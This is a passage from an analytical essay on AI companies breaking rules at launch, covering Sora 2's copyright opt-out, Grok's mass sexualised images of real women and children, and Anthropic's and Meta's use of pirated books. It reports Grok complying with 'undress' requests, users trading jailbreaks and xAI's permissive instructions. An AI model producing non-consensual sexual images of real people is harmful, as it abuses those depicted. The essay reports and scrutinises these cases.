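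OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, denied the charge in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). Chang said the opt-out launch was "absolutely not a press stunt" and "not intentional in the slightest", and described a deliberative process that included consulting rights holders before and after the release. His denial answers Lee, but it doesn't show that the launch was a mistake, because a company can dislike bad publicity and still release a product that it expects to break a rule. If anything, the consultation makes ignorance harder to believe, because the studios were likely to object as soon as they heard the policy.

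Seven months earlier, OpenAI had also responded to a British government proposal to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. In its submission, later published as *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI objected that there was no reliable technical standard for opting out, so developers would struggle to tell which works were off limits. It also feared that most copyrighted data would become unavailable. It wanted a broad copyright exception with no opt-out.

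Sora's opt-out policy did not contradict those objections, which concerned training rather than the videos Sora generates. The policy is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI told the government about outputs. OpenAI said that infringing outputs cause "clear, identifiable economic harm to creatives" and suggested that the law could require developers to take reasonable measures to prevent them. It listed tools for doing so, including models trained to refuse requests for infringing material and classifiers that block outputs as the model generates them.

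The submission also contains an innocent reason for launching without strict filters, which is that they block lawful uses. The refusal to draw Dracula shows this was a real problem. Still, OpenAI had a rough filter running within eight days of launch, so it could probably have launched with one if it had been willing to annoy users or wait a little.

OpenAI probably accepted a known risk. It knowingly departed from the custom of asking permission, so the breach was deliberate in the sense used here. It is not known whether OpenAI also expected to lose in court, and it may have believed that fair use would protect it.

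### What the launch gained

The analytics firm Appfigures estimated the app's downloads. Broderick and Bumas split its estimates by type of phone, while Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives totals. The two reports give different figures for December. All figures are in millions.

| Period | iPhone (Broderick and Bumas) | Android (Broderick and Bumas) | Both (Neowin) |
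|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to end of October 2025 | 2.7 | not yet available | 3.0 |
| November 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| December 2025 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| January 2026 | | | 1.2 |

Total downloads were close to 10 million by the end of January. Only about a million came in the first five days, so roughly nine-tenths came after OpenAI had begun its retreat. The first week's publicity must have brought in some of the later users, but features that raised no copyright problem also attracted people. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul, an investor in OpenAI, let anyone put him in a video, and Rosenberg reports that this led to over a billion views in six days.

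Ubergizmo (2026) puts the Sora app's lifetime in-app revenue at $2.1 million. This understates Sora's total revenue, most of which came from subscribers to OpenAI's paid plans, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. The same article estimates that Sora was losing about $1 million a day.

Those losses make it hard to tell what OpenAI gained from the violation. Sora's users could make videos for free, and Altman complained within days that they were making far more than OpenAI had expected. Each additional user who came to make SpongeBob clips therefore increased OpenAI's costs. The violation may have lost the company money, although OpenAI presumably hoped to charge those users later.

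### How much credit the launch deserves for the Disney deal

The Disney agreement was potentially worth much more than the downloads. Broderick and Bumas suggest that Sora may have been a shrewd advertisement to attract such a partner, and the launch gave OpenAI evidence of demand. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *'Creativity is the new productivity'* that Altman said users' appetite for Disney characters was "sort-of off the charts". Bob Iger, Disney's chief executive, said the company would rather take part in AI's growth than watch it happen.

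But Iger said the groundwork for the deal began at a meeting with Altman in 2022. Disney had also opted out of Sora, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, so its characters should not have been part of the launch. Iger said Disney chose OpenAI because it had agreed to a licence fee and safeguards. Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter on the day of the announcement because their talks had failed. If Iger's account is right, OpenAI's willingness to negotiate mattered more than its launch policy, and OpenAI might have won the same deal after a lawful launch.

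Disney's planned $1 billion investment would not have been profit for OpenAI, because Disney would have received shares in return. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI was to pay for the characters in warrants, which are rights to buy more shares, rather than in cash. The companies still had to negotiate final contracts when they announced the deal.

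### Why the lead faded

AppleInsider blames the loss of the characters for waning interest in Sora, which it says began immediately. The November peak in total downloads, a month after the switch, is weak evidence against this, because the Android version came out on 4 November and iPhone downloads fell by about 30 per cent that month. A better objection is that Sora stayed at the top of the App Store for its first few weeks, as TheWrap's *Why Disney Is Betting $1 Billion on OpenAI as Tech Wars Escalate* reports. The filters were in place for most of that time.

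Broderick and Bumas think the novelty wore off. They found that the most successful Sora clips on other platforms all appeared in the first week or two after launch. That timing fits either explanation, and both may be partly true. The number of users fell from about a million to 500,000 and never recovered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*.

The app also lacked the network effects that might have protected a pioneer. Users could easily post their Sora videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, where they already had audiences. This gave OpenAI free publicity, but the rival platforms got the views. People who only wanted to watch the clips had little reason to install Sora.

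The violation had even less to do with Sora's closure. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that OpenAI wanted Sora's computing power for its coding and business products; legal liability was not the reason. Altman gave the same explanation in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*: "It's always about compute." He also said, in an interview quoted by MediaPost, that succeeding with Sora in its existing form would have pushed OpenAI into decisions it didn't want to make. Executives have an obvious reason to describe a failed product this way, but the closure is still an example of a developer leaving a market because it had a better use for its resources.

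### What OpenAI risked paying

On the day of the launch, The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025) quoted the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley as saying that OpenAI was "certainly opening themselves up to lawsuits in particular cases". Lemley pointed to Anthropic's settlement of at least $1.5 billion over pirated books, which had already shown that copyright claims against AI companies could be expensive.

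Statutory damages, however, are set per work infringed, so a million clips based on one cartoon would count as one work. At the maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, 200 works would cost $30 million, a small sum for OpenAI, then valued at $500 billion. Because damages do not rise with the number of clips, they give a developer no reason to slow its growth once it has broken the rule. Owners can instead claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits, but a loss-making app has little profit to recover.

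The app's ordinary losses were probably larger. At $1 million a day, they would have come to about $175 million between the app's launch and the announcement that it would close, more than the maximum statutory damages for a thousand works. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue in the United States, so OpenAI may not know the full legal cost until late 2028.

### What rivals did

Meta had announced Vibes, its own app for sharing AI videos, a week before Sora's launch. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) also noted that ChatGPT's image generator could already recreate the worlds of *Star Wars* and *The Simpsons*. Film studios had recently sued the makers of other image and video generators. OpenAI was therefore extending an existing practice in a market that a large competitor had just entered.

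Some developers complied when copyright owners objected. Iger said Character.AI, which makes chatbots with fictional personalities, corrected the problem soon after Disney sent it a cease-and-desist letter. This shows that Disney could enforce its rights against a smaller company without waiting for a court judgment.

Sora had lost its lead by March 2026, when it averaged 4.7 million monthly users and Kling AI, a Chinese video app, averaged 7.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026). This comparison would help test the equilibrium claim only if Kling had followed a stricter copyright policy, which user numbers can't establish.

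ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, four months after OpenAI changed its policy. The release therefore can't have influenced OpenAI's launch decision. At most, it could show whether a later entrant copied OpenAI's approach.

### The five points

| Point | Sora 2 |
|---|---|
| How clear the rule was | The custom of asking permission was clear. The law leaned against OpenAI, but fair use left some doubt. |
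| What the firm knew | It knew that copyrighted characters would appear and had ways to block them. Whether it expected to lose in court is unknown. |
| What it gained, and for how long | A few weeks at the top of the App Store and about 10 million downloads in four months, most of them after the retreat. The app lost money. |
| What it paid, and when | It restricted the app within about a week, which annoyed users. Any damages would come much later and would probably be small for a company of its size. |
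| What rivals did | Some already faced complaints or lawsuits over similar conduct. No rival is known to have lost ground by refusing to draw the characters, so the claim that OpenAI had to break the rule to compete remains unproven. |

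## Grok and sexualised images of real people

While the best-known characters in Sora's videos belonged to large companies that could sue or sell a licence, the people in Grok's images were mostly women, many of them ordinary X users who had only posted a photograph. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and has owned X since March 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

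### How the images spread

xAI began loosening its rules on sexual content in the spring of 2025, according to a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. It asked the staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would see disturbing material, including sexual content. The company had previously told several teams to skip such material so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer that had changed. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. In June, a post on X about these edits got more than 27 million views.

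In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could use them. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

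The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced roughly 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 of children. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from those 11 days. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in a fluid meant to look sexual. About 65 per cent of the sample met this definition, including 101 images of children. CCDH then applied these proportions to all the images Grok produced in the period, about 4.6 million judging by its figures.

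The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the 65 per cent. Chance matters more for the images of children, because a count of 101 is compatible with a total between about 19,000 and 28,000. For the 3 million, the definition is a bigger problem than the sampling. The figure includes images of adults in ordinary swimwear, even if the person was not real or had agreed to the picture, so it is not a count of illegal images.

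The New York Times used a different method and got a lower number. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 41 per cent of what Grok posted. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X, so a second organisation's finding of abuse on a similar scale is useful corroboration. Both estimates used data from X, so they leave out anything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

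### What the January limits left open

On 8 January X restricted image creation to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later it announced that nobody could use Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not fulfil most requests to put people in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and the website still produced sexual images in private. xAI had said it would also block images of real people in revealing clothing in the app, but only where they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make them there.

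Virginia later sued and claimed that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The state also alleges that users openly traded "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and that the companies were slow to respond.

xAI gave up less than the developer in the launch game that withdrew its feature after a month of protest. It closed the public part of the feature, which had caused the outcry, and kept much of the private part.

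### How clear the rule was

The law was clear on sexualised images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes child sexual abuse material as the content whose illegality is least in doubt. The law on images of adults varied more from place to place, and a computer-generated image of someone in a bikini is a harder legal case than a computer-generated nude. But regulators in California, Britain and the European Union all alleged that the features appeared to break laws on sexual imagery. X itself accepted that the images were illegal in some places when it promised to block them there.

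The images went against industry custom and the company's own promises. The largest AI developers had typically placed strict limits on such images. In January X said it would "continue to have zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity, which implies the policy was already in force when Grok began posting the pictures. OpenAI could argue that fair use protected Sora's videos, but xAI had no comparable defence for sexualised images of children.

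### What xAI knew

According to two people cited by Siddiqui and colleagues, safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, and that these images might be illegal. Neither Musk nor the companies answered the newspaper's detailed questions. It is unclear whether "management" included whoever approved the December launch. X's detection system also had a known gap, because it mostly found child abuse material by matching it against a database of known images, and a newly generated image would not match any of them.

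Some of the same reporting suggests disorganisation more than a plan. X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to talk to. For most of 2025, xAI had only two or three people trying to prevent major harms, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI. Three senior employees who oversaw safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, just as the company was opening image editing to everyone. A company with so few safety staff might fail to act on a warning without deciding to ignore it.

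But xAI could have learned what Grok would do without any warning, because Grok had been producing sexualised images of real people since the spring. If the 90 per cent estimate is even roughly right, anyone who checked would have known that opening the tool to all of X would produce many images of undressed strangers. That makes the violation deliberate in the sense used here, at least for images of adults. The evidence is weaker for images of children. The warnings show that staff saw the risk, but not that the people in charge of the launch thought it likely.

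The reporting also supplies a motive. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI and championed a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. The company released a flirtatious animated companion instructed to be jealous and possessive of the user. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who appeared in some of the abusive images, said that Musk often showed her messages in which he told engineers to make Grok more "based". She was in a custody dispute with Musk at the time, so her account deserves some caution.

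Musk and the company deny that they intended this. In January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Jerusalem Post. That could be true without contradicting CCDH's estimate, because CCDH also counted images of children in underwear or swimwear. He also said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that any exceptions came from "adversarial hacking" and were fixed immediately. In November the company blamed "bad actors", said it had promptly tightened its protections, and called sexual content involving minors abhorrent.

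Users typed simple requests for these images in public, and Grok complied more than a million times in nine days. Hacking therefore can't explain most of the images, though it may explain some of the worst.

### The suspicion that the outcry was the aim

In March 2026, prosecutors in Paris told American authorities that someone may have deliberately provoked the controversy to inflate the value of X and xAI before a planned stock-market listing. BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*, citing Le Monde, reports that prosecutors read several of Musk's posts as incitements to make non-consensual images. Musk had expressed delight at Grok's "undressing" abilities at the height of the controversy.

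Musk had a financial interest in a higher valuation for xAI. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, xAI granted him an award on 26 November 2025 that paid out in shares as the company's valuation passed set milestones. xAI reached the first milestone before it merged with SpaceX in February, and Musk received about 25 million SpaceX shares, which would have been worth $3.4 billion at the price investors paid in June. In March, SpaceX cancelled those shares and replaced the whole award with one that also requires it to build enormous data centres in space.

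Wanting a higher valuation is weak evidence of a plot, because most chief executives who are paid in shares want one. The prosecutors' theory also requires Musk to have expected that a scandal over images of undressed women and children would attract investors. A simpler explanation is that he wanted more people to use Grok and didn't much care how they used it. That would explain the posts equally well, and it fits the push for usage that had begun months earlier. Under either explanation, the fourteenfold jump after 31 December makes it hard to believe he played no part.

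Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits on 23 November 2026. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a product that lagged behind its rivals, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that SpaceX "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" (Oregon Department of Justice, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026).

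The states still have to prove these allegations, and as Rankin notes, both complaints draw heavily on news reports, so they do not independently confirm the Washington Post's account. The most useful evidence in Virginia's complaint is xAI's own published instructions for Grok. According to Virginia, xAI told the model to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Someone at xAI had evidently considered requests involving young people and chosen a permissive rule.

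xAI's "Spicy" mode needs more careful handling. SpaceX told investors that it had designed such modes to be "less reserved", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Musk has said that Grok allows partial nudity only of imaginary adults. A product that draws imaginary nudes need not harm anyone, so the existence of the mode doesn't prove that xAI wanted users to undress real people. It does mean that xAI needed a reliable way to tell real people from imaginary ones.

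### What xAI gained

Daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 per cent higher between 1 and 19 January than in the same period of December, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The app had usually ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps, but it rose into the top ten and reached first place in some countries. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the company's highest engagement ever.

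Nobody can say how much of this came from the images. Bier didn't mention them. Musk was promoting a new Grok model at the time, and credited the app's success to its "up-to-the-second information". Some people presumably downloaded Grok because it was in the news. People also didn't need the app to make the public images, since Grok worked inside X. But 11 of the 19 days came after X put its own tool behind a paywall, when the app may have attracted people who wanted to keep making such images.

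It is also unclear how long the gain lasted. SpaceX warned investors in its filing that use of any AI app can fluctuate and that Grok had seen periods of falling downloads and activity, but it did not say when these occurred.

The revenue figures are also inconclusive. SpaceX's AI division took in $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 247 per cent more than a year earlier, but SiliconANGLE reports that $1.6 billion of this came from new cloud-computing contracts. The remaining $960 million is about 30 per cent more than the whole division's revenue a year earlier. Subscribers who joined in January may account for some of that increase or almost none of it.

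### What it has cost so far

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025, according to the WIRED article *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. This is the most widely quoted figure for the cost, but only part of the money was for complaints about Grok's images. Much of it probably related to older disputes, because most of the images appeared after the end of December.

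By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The legal matters in that report also included privacy claims, patent disputes and content moderation (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). The reserve may have shrunk because SpaceX paid some claims or became more optimistic about others.

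Even if the whole $354 million were for Grok's images, SpaceX could easily afford it. The company's second-quarter revenue was $7.8 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations*), so the reserve equals about four days' sales. The broker XTB valued SpaceX at $1.6 trillion. If the episode raised that value by even 0.025%, the gain would be $400 million, more than the entire reserve.

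The reserve probably understates the expected sanction, because SpaceX includes only losses that are "probable and reasonably estimable". A $2 billion fine with a 30 per cent chance of being imposed would add nothing to the reserve, but it would add $600 million to the expected sanction before any discount for delay.

The company also lost access to some markets. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and Satter, Wang and Dastin found that SpaceX had acknowledged in its draft filing that such inquiries had led to a loss of market access in the past. As with the polluters and financial firms in earlier studies, there is little sign that the stock market punished the company for harming outsiders. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). By early August its shares were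 trading below the offer price, but Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) connects this with impatience for progress in AI.

### Proceedings in Europe and the United States

The European Commission opened an investigation of X in late January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual reports under this law, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item".

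Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its assessment. The Commission's answer matters for other platforms too, because a company that can choose which products to assess can leave out the riskiest one. By 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening the case, the Commission had not reached a decision. Vergnolle also reports intense pressure from the American government to scale back enforcement of the law.

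In the same week, an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make clothed people appear undressed, took effect under the AI Act. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the existing ones. The new ban does have the advantage that a developer can't avoid it by leaving a chatbot out of a risk report. It may deter the next developer, but it came too late to influence xAI's decision in December 2025.

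Britain's communications regulator opened its own investigation in January. That investigation and inquiries in Canada, Brazil and California were still under way in late April.

French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into X's algorithms in January 2025 and later widened it to include Holocaust denial by Grok and the sexual deepfakes. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and spreading pornographic images of minors (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*). Investigators searched X's French offices in February and summoned Musk to a voluntary interview on 20 April, but he did not attend. The US Justice Department refused to help, accusing France of using its courts to interfere with an American business.

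The French case could eventually test Barry and Pollman's view that executives are more careful when they might go to prison. So far, it suggests that the threat is much weaker when the executive lives abroad and his own government supports him.

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law. The total depends on whether the court counts false statements about safeguards or the consumers they misled. There may be only a few dozen such statements, which would make the penalty trivial, but a million misled consumers would bring it to $2.5 billion. Unlike the copyright damages that OpenAI risked, a penalty counted per consumer would grow with the number of people affected.

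Virginia also wants the companies to give up their "ill-gotten gains", and *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026) reports a similar demand for any profits from the tool. Those profits will be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many users or subscribers the images attracted.

Both states have named SpaceX as a defendant, which makes it more likely that someone can pay a large judgment. When xAI opened the tool to everyone, it was still a separate company with heavy losses, and its managers may have expected to have much less to lose. If they did, they were in the position of the firm Shavell describes, which cannot pay for all the harm it causes.

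### Did rivals follow?

Competition does not seem to have forced xAI to offer this feature. Its rivals should have felt the same competitive pressure once Grok began to climb the rankings, but they seem to have resisted it, at least in the first weeks. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Washington Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other image-altering service. Virginia alleges that most major developers had built their products so that they could not produce sexualised images at all.

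ChatGPT and Google's Gemini clearly remained competitive while keeping a rule that Grok was breaking in public. Both were in the App Store's top ten when Grok entered it, though the ranking can't show whether either lost some users to Grok.

This doesn't prove that xAI acted against its own interests. The middle range of the launch game also has a single violator, but its rival complies only because the rule is already broken, whereas OpenAI and Google had strict limits before xAI opened its tool to everyone. The firms may have different incentives. An app dozens of places down the rankings has fewer customers to lose in a scandal than a market leader, and more to gain from attention. The laggard's best reply could then be to break the rule even though the leaders' best reply is to keep it. That would still be an equilibrium, but xAI could not claim that its rivals' violations had left it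 no choice.

It would also have to be true that Grok would have done worse with ordinary safeguards. xAI had other ways to stand out, including a new model and direct access to posts on X, and it could have offered nude images of fictional people without letting users undress real people in images. It is unknown how many of the January downloads a safer Grok would have attracted.

The leading developers' restraint may not last. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told the Washington Post that most companies had once avoided realistic images of real people but were now removing those limits as they tried to prove that they were growing. Letting users make realistic pictures of politicians is still very different from letting them digitally undress strangers.

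### The five points

| Point | Grok |
|---|---|
| How clear the rule was | Very clear for images of children. The law on adults varied by country, but industry custom and X's own policy were both against non-consensual sexual images. |
| What the firm knew | Grok had reportedly been undressing people for months, and staff had reportedly warned management. Musk denies knowing of any naked images of minors. An intention to cause the outcry is unproven. |
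| What it gained, and for how long | Downloads up 72 per cent in early January, a place in the App Store's top ten and record engagement on X. The share due to the images and the length of the gain are unknown. |
| What it paid, and when | Temporary bans in two countries and part of a litigation reserve that fell from $530 million to $354 million. The EU case was undecided after ten months, and Virginia and Oregon sued almost eleven months after the images peaked. |
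| What rivals did | The largest kept stricter limits, and ChatGPT and Gemini stayed in the top ten. This counts against the claim that every developer had to break the rule, though breaking it may still have paid for a company that was behind. |

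## Pirated books as training data: Anthropic and Meta

Pirated training data is hidden from users, whereas anyone could see Sora's cartoon characters and Grok's images of undressed strangers on the day of release. Anthropic began downloading pirated books in early 2021, two years before it opened its chatbot Claude to the public. Meta first downloaded a pirate library in October 2022, four months before it released the first of its Llama models. Neither product had a visible feature that broke a rule, so the piracy was not strictly a violation at launch.

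The copying still affects the launch, because it can let a developer launch sooner, or with a better model, than it lawfully could. Language models learn from text, and books are some of the best text available. Buying and scanning books, or licensing them from their owners, takes months and costs money. A pirate library supplies millions of books quickly and for free.

### What Anthropic took and what it knew

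Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In January or February 2021, just after Anthropic was founded, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, an online collection of 196,640 books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. According to Alsup, Mann or the company knew each time that the books were pirated.

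Anthropic could have bought books from many places, but Alsup wrote that it preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup ruled before any trial and accepted the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies, so a jury might have seen some of them differently. But Anthropic accepted, for the purposes of that ruling, that it had acted in bad faith, and argued that this should not decide the case.

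A company can know that a library is pirated without expecting to lose in court. The *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), by the authors' lawyers Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, says that no court had previously recognised, on an evidentiary record, a claim against an AI company for acquiring pirated works. Anthropic may have thought that a lawful purpose would excuse the downloads. It later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. The breach was still deliberate in the sense used here, at least as a breach of custom, because everyone knows that people are supposed to pay for books.

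In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse, although another large technology company soon reached a licensing agreement with a publisher. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

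This purchase gives a rough idea of how much time the piracy saved. Alsup described the millions of scanned books in June 2025, 16 months after Anthropic hired Turvey. If Anthropic had started the same work when it was founded, it might have had its library by mid-2022, well before Claude's public release in March 2023. But a new company would have had less money and fewer people for the job, so the piracy may have saved Anthropic scarce cash more than time.

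### What Alsup decided

Alsup held that training language models on the authors' books was fair use. He compared it to the way people read books and later write their own. He said the case would have been different if Claude had given users copies of the authors' work, but they had not claimed that it did. He also approved Anthropic's scanning of books it had bought, because each digital copy replaced a paper one and Anthropic did not distribute it.

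Alsup refused to excuse the pirated library. Anthropic argued that the downloads were just a step towards training, but it had kept books it had decided never to train on, and planned to "store everything forever". Alsup concluded that Anthropic had built a general-purpose library that it could have paid for. He noted that earlier fair-use decisions on software had not contemplated excusing even the first unauthorised copy, which would give the copier an "artificial head start".

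Alsup doubted that a developer could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. But he did not need to settle this, because Anthropic had kept the pirated copies. He ordered a trial on the pirated library and the damages, including whether the infringement was wilful. He added that buying a copy later would not cancel Anthropic's liability, though it might reduce the damages.

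### How Meta gave up on licences

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled on *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors. His *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how Meta first tried to get books lawfully. One Meta employee wrote that it was "really important for us to get books data ASAP". Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and the company approached several major publishers.

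Meta's negotiations with publishers went badly. Individual authors, not publishers, generally owned the right to license books for AI training, and no organisation could license those rights collectively. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. Meta had downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether books like these were worth licensing. In spring 2023 it decided to train on the LibGen copies. It then checked that LibGen held most of the works it could have licensed from certain publishers, and stopped trying to license them. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines several pirate libraries.

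It is unclear who made the decision. Publishers Weekly reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved it, but Chhabria wrote only that it followed "escalation" to him. James Beldock testified for Meta in August 2026 that the leaders of FAIR, Meta's AI research group, had approved LibGen. He said Meta did not know which individuals had approved it, according to *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a website that follows AI copyright cases. Beldock also testified that lawyers took part in Meta's reviews of datasets. If they reviewed this one, Meta would find it hard to say that nobody had considered the law.

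Publishers Weekly attributes Meta's choice to its expected revenue. Meta forecast that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, but only a small and unknown part of that depended on getting books from pirates instead of licensing them. The forecast is more useful as evidence that price was probably not the obstacle, because the $100 million that Meta considered spending is about 0.02 per cent of even the lower figure. A company expecting that much revenue has much more reason to avoid the delay that licensing might cause than to save $100 million.

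### Why Meta won, and what remains of the case

Chhabria thought training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model could flood the market with competing books. He still ruled for Meta on copying the books for training, because the thirteen authors who sued had presented no meaningful evidence of such harm. He stressed that the decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

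Chhabria also disagreed with Alsup about piracy. He reasoned that a court should judge a download by its ultimate purpose, so Meta's downloads had the same transformative purpose as the training. The law was therefore less clear than the custom. A developer that expected fair use to cover its downloads was taking a risk, but Chhabria's reasoning later gave that position some support.

The size of the lawsuit mattered at least as much. *Kadrey* was not a class action when Chhabria ruled, and Meta had downloaded at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books. Even if each had been a different work, statutory damages would have been at most about $100 million. Alsup, by contrast, certified a class of copyright owners in July 2025 that eventually covered almost half a million works.

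Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* reports that one claim remained in *Kadrey* by September 2026. The plaintiffs say Meta distributed their books as well as copying them, because it used BitTorrent, a system whose users normally upload pieces of a file to others while they download it. Meta replies that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, and Beldock called any distribution unintentional. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop uploading once a download was complete, but it apparently did not stop uploading during the download.

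The authors suing Meta are still trying to find out who made the decisions. On 19 October 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta, in *Kadrey* and four related suits, to name everyone who had approved downloads of certain pirated datasets. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it deleted in July 2023 (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026).

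Meta's possible costs are therefore still uncertain. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the thirteen authors asked Chhabria in June for permission to appeal his fair-use ruling. Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that textbook authors filed a separate proposed class action over Llama's training in July.

### What $1.5 billion amounts to

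Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class certification and to halt the case, but on 25 August 2025 it agreed to settle. It would pay $1.5 billion plus interest for 482,460 works, or about $3,109 each before legal fees. The table shows what the same works would have cost at other rates. The $20 rate is a law professor's estimate of the average price of a book, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025).

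| Basis | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a book | $20 | $9.6 million |
| Statutory minimum for ordinary infringement | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum without wilfulness | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Statutory maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

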